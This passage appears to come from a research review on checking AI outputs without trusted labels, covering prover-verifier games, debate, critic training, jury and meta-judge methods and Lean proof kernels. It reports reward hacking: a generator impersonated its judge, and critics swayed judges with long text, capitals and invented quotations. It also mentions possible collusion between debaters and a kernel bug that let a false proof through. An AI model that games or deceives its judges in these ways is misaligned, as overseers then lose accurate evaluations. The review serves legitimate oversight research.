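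On a toy problem that the generator solved almost perfectly, the discriminators trained alongside it stopped being useful for telling real samples from fakes, as the theory predicts. Discriminators trained against ten past versions of the generator remained useful. Olsson and colleagues also covered real photographs with black rectangles, and the discriminators rated pictures with a few small rectangles as more fake than pictures that were mostly or entirely black. A discriminator learns to tell real images from the fakes made by the generators it trains against, and no generator had made fakes like these.

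### Prover-verifier games

A similar game can train a judge for questions that have right answers. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the judge is a verifier that must answer yes or no. A more powerful but untrusted network, the prover, sends it a message arguing for yes, whatever the right answer is. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and is its adversary when the right answer is no.

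One example is deciding whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learns to check that location. If there is no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or search the whole image.

The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Such an arrangement is called complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. The training penalties are meant to produce both properties. The verifier's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the prover's is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the answer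 is no and the verifier is 90% sure of yes, the verifier's penalty is about 2.3 and the prover's is about 0.1.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. The order turns out to be decisive:

| Order of play | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy | It can simply adopt "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, and learns no way of checking |
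| The prover commits first, before anyone sees the question | Its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | A complete and sound method is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |

The verifier has to commit to a way of checking before it faces a prover, so the method must withstand even the cleverest prover. The guarantee assumes that some method available to the verifier is complete and sound, and that training reaches the equilibrium. The verifier also learns from correct labels, so the regress again ends at a dataset.

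In experiments on two algorithmic tasks, the verifiers learned to get reliable information from untrusted provers. They still did so after the researchers froze them and optimised the prover's messages to convince them. Verifiers that had trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. These results support the second view quite directly. They also lend some support to the first, since a judge may be safe to freeze once it has trained against a good enough adversary. The evidence is limited, however, because the tasks were small and had exact answers.

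In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models solving school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted, and retrained the verifier between rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the game optimises for reasoning that is easy to check, not for true conclusions. Training a model to be easy to check can also make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. Accuracy did not suffer and the solutions looked easier to follow, although the researchers had not yet measured this with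 human readers.

### Debate

For some questions, no single message gives the judge enough to check the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two models argue before a human judge. Both models see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, and the models learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, developers can use the opening answer without holding the debate.

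Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare every possible holiday. Debate works only if, in the researchers' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called that an empirical question for any particular setting.

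They also gave a mathematical argument for the power of debate, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. By itself, this judge can settle only problems that are quick to solve. If a model can show it evidence, it can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. Each further round of argument and reply lets the judge settle harder problems. With enough rounds and perfect play, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

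Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can expose an error in a huge calculation. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The opponent asks how many are in each half, and the debater says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The total is wrong, so at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks the upper one. The debater then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent picks the second group, then 14 to 15, and finally 15. The judge only has to see that 15 is 3 times 5. Four splits are enough for the numbers below 16, and a hundred are enough for the numbers below 2^100, which nobody could check one by one.

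The opponent in this story always knows which half is wrong, but working that out for large numbers could take an exponential amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that neither debater can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, with progress on this problem. But when Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play that game, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, so ordinary training may not find a game's good equilibrium even when one exists.

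### Does debate help the judge?

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment on handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about their values.

Later studies moved to language, and most compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky and colleagues recount that the clearest gains came when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything, so some of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence rather than exposing errors. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) found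 that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training a single model to persuade them did not.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on the harder case, in which nothing is hidden. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a critic running on the same model produced a response agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, with reasons. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the judge on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also read samples of its reasoning to see how often it did its own checking.

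| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
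| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

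Debate also seems to help people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that it improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy did not help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with about 50% after reading a single advocate. Even with a debate, people got more than two in five questions wrong, though each question had only two possible answers.

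Language models gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, language models assigned human personas reached 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. The benefit seems to depend on the judge and the topic, so a developer would have to test debate on both before relying on it.

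### Training against a critic

None of these tests of debate with a visible problem shows what happens when a generator trains on the judge's verdicts, the situation that matters most to the second view. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, tested this on competition mathematics. One model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights never changed.

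The generator wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and the judge read both and voted eight times. If the generator got six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. In this setup, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one generator without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to include text that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept about the same accuracy for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed at its peak. Peak accuracy differed little, at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the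 stability more important, because developers without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, the critic learned to fool the judge too. Without a length limit, its critiques became very long, it won almost every time, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and against a deliberately weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution. Telling it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded for objecting. Letting the generator reply helped the weakened judge, although the replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

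In the experiment, an adversary protected a fixed judge during training, as the second view predicts. But the adversary also put the judge under a new kind of pressure, and the protection depended on a word limit that may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Weak critics, shared errors and false alarms

A critic that finds no flaw gives little reassurance unless it is good at finding flaws. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before use, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. This test needs problems with known answers, so it is the same kind of validation study that the first view relies on, applied to the critic.

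Defenders of debate reply that the critic can keep up with the generator, since it can be a copy of the generator and improve along with it. Researchers have not settled how much the critic needs to train. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not train was no better than using no critic. But they also cite a study that selected the best of several outputs instead of training. In that study, adding a critic helped, and optimising the critic helped only a little more.

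A critic that is a copy of the generator may share its mistakes. If the generator treats a false theorem as true, so will its copy, and the judge may as well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives this concern some support by describing errors that a generator learned when trained against itself as judge, and that were not confined to that judge. Rewarding the critic for winning makes it search harder, but it gets no reward for a flaw that the judge cannot recognise. The two models could also collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives accurate results only if both sides are trying to win, and propose starting training before the models are misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge.

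The hardest problem for the second view is that someone must still decide whether a reported flaw is real. In a GAN the dataset settles this, and in a prover-verifier game the labels do, but in debate the judge must decide, and the judge's reliability was the original question. Kenton and colleagues ran a test in which they trained only the critic and used the correct answers to reward it. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

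The defenders reply that the judge's question has become easier, since checking one disputed step takes less work than checking a whole solution. They add that the judge doesn't have to be right about every accusation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers will discard the critiques and keep only the generator's first answer, so a false accusation does no harm if it teaches the generator to write solutions that stand up to attack. This seems right as long as the critic's success depends on what the generator writes. If the critic wins almost regardless, as in the collapse without a word limit, correct solutions no longer earn more reward than incorrect ones.

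On this plan, people would write the rules of the debate, audit its results and revise the protocol instead of grading outputs. Another proposal is to replace the single judge with a jury, so that a debater cannot win by exploiting one judge's habits. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people, weighted by confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy people reached in the study. Juries of language models showed no significant gain from voting after a debate, even when the researchers increased the jury size from three to seven.

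## Third view: judges can check one another

On the third view, developers can learn about judges by comparing their verdicts, even when nobody knows the right answers, so they don't have to trust any single judge. If two judges disagree about whether a summary is accurate, at least one is wrong. Several judges with different weaknesses are probably right when they agree.

The simplest way to use several judges is a jury that decides by majority vote. Suppose three judges each judge 80% of summaries correctly and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's error doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98% of the time. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury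 theorem of 1785. As Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the theorem holds that if voters are independent and better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as voters are added.

Without independence, the same three judges can do much better or much worse. Each makes 20 errors in 100 summaries, and the jury's accuracy depends on where those errors fall:

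| Where the errors fall | Summaries the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same summary | 100 |
| Errors are independent | 89.6 on average |
| All three judges err on the same 20 summaries | 80 |
| Errors always come in pairs, on 30 summaries | 70 |

### Estimating accuracy from the votes

A majority vote gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each grader's accuracy from the votes alone. They were interested in doctors assessing cases for which nobody had the right answer. The method alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

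1. Estimate the right grade for each item from the votes, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable.
2. Treat those estimates as the answer key, and work out how often each judge gives each grade when the right grade is "good" and when it is "bad".

A simplified case shows how votes can contain this information. Suppose judges A, B and C are better than chance, make independent errors, and are equally accurate on good and bad summaries. A and B agree on 74% of summaries, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For a judge with accuracy p, let m = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that the product of their m values is twice their agreement rate minus 1:

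- m_A × m_B = 0.48
- m_A × m_C = 0.32
- m_B × m_C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives m_A² = 0.64, so m_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

The calculation assumes that the judges are independent once the right grade is fixed, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the method to language-model judges. If A, B and C were copies of one judge that is right 60% of the time, they would always agree, and the formula would estimate all three to be 100% accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the assumption and models the dependence between judges, which can arise when they share a prompt or a weakness. In Kohli's tests on language-model juries, the original method did slightly worse than a majority vote on one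 dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

### Judges of judges

A developer can have a meta-judge examine another judge's evaluation instead of counting votes. Some of the systems that Silva and colleagues describe also show the meta-judge the grading rubric or several competing evaluations. The meta-judge may score an evaluation, so that developers can discard those below a threshold. It may instead pick the better of two evaluations or combine several into a new verdict. Developers can also use its choices to train the first judge.

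In one system, called Meta-Rewarding, a single small model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments. Training on the results raised its win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. But both benchmarks use language-model judges, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), so the model may partly have learned what such judges rate highly. Its agreement with people improved less in later rounds of training.

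*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a meta-judge to train a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The researchers first had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded the verifier for matching those scores. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing flaws. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score based on invented flaws earned little or no reward.

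The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had supplied both the training reward and these quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned to write whatever the meta-verifier scored highly. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers labelled new proofs without people. They generated many analyses of each proof, used several meta-checks to vote on each analysis that reported a flaw, and passed the proof if no reported flaw was upheld. Comparisons with experts are better evidence than the meta-verifier's scores. The researchers' quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. Experts also graded the finished system's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Much of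 the training therefore ran without people, although they set the initial standard and checked the final results.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its meta-verifier receives the image, the prompt and the verifier's description of the fault, and scores whether that fault is present.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) uses the term for a different technique. A language model damages real texts in controlled ways, so developers know which versions are worse and can test a scoring method on them without human grades. In multilingual question answering, the resulting rankings of scoring methods correlated above 0.9 with rankings based on human grades. As with the test of FID on damaged photographs, the limitation is that artificial damage may be unlike real errors.

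Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking layers of language models has limited value, because the models have similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks whether an evaluation is consistent, not whether it is correct. The DeepSeek system is a partial exception, since its meta-verifier could check against the proof itself and had learned from experts.

### Consistency alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes using only arithmetic to check whether the judges' verdicts are compatible with the accuracy a developer requires. The check doesn't assume that the judges are independent.

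Suppose one judge approves 90 of 100 answers and another approves 30. The first must have approved at least 60 answers that the second rejected. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they have made at least 60 errors between them. At least one judge has therefore made 30 or more errors and is at most 70% accurate. A developer who requires 75% accuracy from both can tell that at least one has failed, without knowing which answers are good.

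The general method tries every possible answer key. If 60 of the 100 answers are good, the first judge approved at least 30 bad ones and the second rejected at least 30 good ones, so both could be 70% accurate. If 80 are good, the first judge could be 90% accurate, but the second at most 50%. No answer key allows both judges to exceed 70%, so the conclusion holds whichever key is correct.

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a grader prefers the first answer, prefers the second or declares a tie. One grader is GPT-4, and the other is the combined vote of the researchers who created MT-Bench. At least two outside experts also voted on each comparison, and their votes serve as an answer key that the alarm does not use. Both graders must be right more than half the time on each of the three kinds of comparison. The 25 comparisons can be divided among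 the three verdicts in 351 ways, and the alarm goes off if none of them allows both graders to meet this requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any requirement above 46%. The published totals seem to support only a weaker result, as one possible answer key shows:

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
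| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the researchers could have right | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 | 15 | 3 |

With this key, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each kind of comparison. No other key lets both do better, so the alarm should go off for a requirement above 67%, but not for one of 50%. Yet both graders fell below 50% on at least one kind of comparison when measured against the experts, so the alarm may not go off even when both have failed. The researchers matched the experts on only one of the four comparisons in which the experts preferred the first answer, and GPT-4 matched them on only one of the seven ties.

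Comparing verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing totals. If two judges each approve 50 of 100 answers but never approve the same one, their totals match, but they disagree on all 100 answers, so at least one of them is at most 50% accurate. For the 25 MT-Bench comparisons, the published item-by-item counts are still consistent with both graders being at least two-thirds accurate.

The method's main limit, which Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, is that agreement never shows that the judges are right. Two judges that approve the same 90 answers might both be perfect, or both be wrong about most of them. The method also can't identify which judge is at fault or establish that the question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which detects that something is wrong but not what caused it. It is most useful when judges make different mistakes, because shared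 mistakes produce no disagreement.

### Judges that favour their own answers

One reason to use several judges is that a language model may favour its own answers, which is called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers may be better than the alternatives. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability. It counts only the difference as self-preference and treats the remaining wrong choices as ordinary error on hard questions.

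*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses another control in a study of medical answers, comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, by about the same amount. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers made little difference, and the effect was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

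Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, suspected that earlier studies had confused self-preference with the effects of the text's style and quality, so they had models grade selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

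These results can be reconciled if judges favour text that resembles what they would have written and also respond to labels. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that a judge recognised as its own, but it persisted when the texts compared were equally predictable to the judge.

Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough to avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between models by how often they gave the same answers, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would predict. They then had nine judges grade the answers of 39 models without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen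 model's answers as correct but 67% of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A jury of different models can cancel out one judge's peculiarities, but not errors that most of its members share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed 33%. But models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also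 found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Kim and colleagues also showed that a judge that doesn't have the right answer accepts a wrong one whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also marks down a stronger model for being right where the judge is wrong.

Asking the same judge several times adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of comparisons, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That judge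 is a poor test of juries, since taking the majority of independent votes lowers accuracy when each vote is right less than half the time. Across all the repeated-vote juries, the paper's predictions for LLMBar were typically wrong by about 8 points when they assumed independence and by less than 1 when they allowed for correlation. Juries that mixed model families also fell short of what independence would predict.

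Kohli tested a more varied jury of nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority verdict served as the right answer. Kohli converted the correlation between judges into an effective number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics in which k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

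effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × r )

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

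Many of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the jury was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with fixed right answers, and 2.7 on the pairs that people found easy. Kohli estimates that similarly sized groups of human graders would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

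Judges with different designs may still share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts without writing any reasoning. Language models from three companies repeated the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On every collection that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared habit of grading more harshly than people could also explain this difference in agreement.

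A jury of models can be unreliable even when it is given the right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models (gpt-5.4, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1) grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jurors could read the code, the analysis and a reference answer. Their agreement with human labels was only 0.16 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two people reached 0.56. The jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

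According to one analysis, null characters in a text would make a program set aside too little memory for copying it. This is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the first null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but the human reviewers rejected it. All three jurors came from one company, so this was not a strong test of diversity. Better instructions might have helped, but when the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury marked almost no analysis as fully correct.

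Defenders of juries can reply that the comparison with ideal, independent voters is too demanding. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the jury's 72.0% was better than a developer could expect from a judge chosen at random. The best single judge matched the jury on this dataset and beat it on three others, but a developer needs to know the right answers to find out which judge is best. The jury was also right more often when it was unanimous (90.9% of pairs) than when it was split (63.1%). A developer with little time for human checking could therefore sensibly start with the split votes, but would also need to sample the unanimous ones to find errors that all the judges share.

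## Fourth view: the last check should be a program that was not learned

Supporters of the fourth view want the chain of checking to end in a program that is fixed, small enough to inspect and not trained on examples. It could be a proof checker for mathematics, a set of tests for computer code, or a simulator that calculates whether a bridge design would carry its load. Juries of language models probably share errors in part because their members had similar training. A pocket calculator instead follows rules of arithmetic that its designers built in, and anyone who doubts an answer can apply the same rules by hand.

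Many supporters work on proof checkers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, wrote in *Lean* (2026) about a program that an AI system had written and then proved correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization" and sees formal proof as a way to protect it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally check every result.

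### How a proof checker works

A Lean user first writes the theorem in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or a machine then supplies a proof in the same language. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic.

A very small theorem shows what the kernel does. It says that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

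theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

The statement comes before ":=" and the proof comes after it. The letter h stands for evidence that A and B are both true. Its second part, h.2, is evidence for B, its first part, h.1, is evidence for A, and the brackets join the two. The kernel works out that the result is evidence for "B and A", compares this with the statement, and accepts the proof. If the proof had been ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would have arrived at "A and B", which does not match the statement, and rejected the proof. A proof of a serious theorem has far more steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way.

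The check does not depend on whether the proof came from a professor, a neural network or a random search. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". In the debate experiments, critics tried to sway the judge with capital letters and invented quotations, but neither would influence a kernel. A bad generator can waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel works.

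This matters more now that AI systems write formal proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Nobody will read a proof that long, but this isn't necessary if a reliable kernel checks it.

### What must still be trusted

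A user who no longer has to trust the generator must still trust the kernel, the compiler that builds it, the hardware that runs it, the logic and its axioms, and the formal statement.

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated definitions, and Kumar's file had an invalid expression in that part. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

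The usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote. The main second kernel is nanoda, but the false disproof also passed a week-old version of it, which had an unrelated bug. The release notes (Lean, 2026) advise anyone who may face malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks kernels like Lean's contain too much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson argues for starting from a few simple principles and deriving the complicated definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that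 a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that a second kernel can catch such errors, although these came from a deliberate search and not from a false theorem that anyone had believed.

So even a program that was not learned needed adversarial testing. Lean (2026) fixed three more errors of this kind in September after AI systems attacked the kernel. But a programmer can find and correct the faulty lines in a kernel, which nobody can yet do reliably with the weights of a neural network. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had also not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

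The logic and its axioms are a smaller worry. An author can add axioms to a Lean file or mark a gap in a proof with "sorry", so a careful reader has Lean list every assumption a theorem depends on. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in set theory with those assumptions.

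That leaves the compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the hardware. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel, four others, and a copy of the official one that stops when it detects certain memory errors. The kernels are written in several programming languages, so a compiler error would have to affect more than one of them in the same way to go unnoticed.

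### Why a system cannot fully certify itself

One of those kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning it will never accept a proof of "False". Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the proof also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

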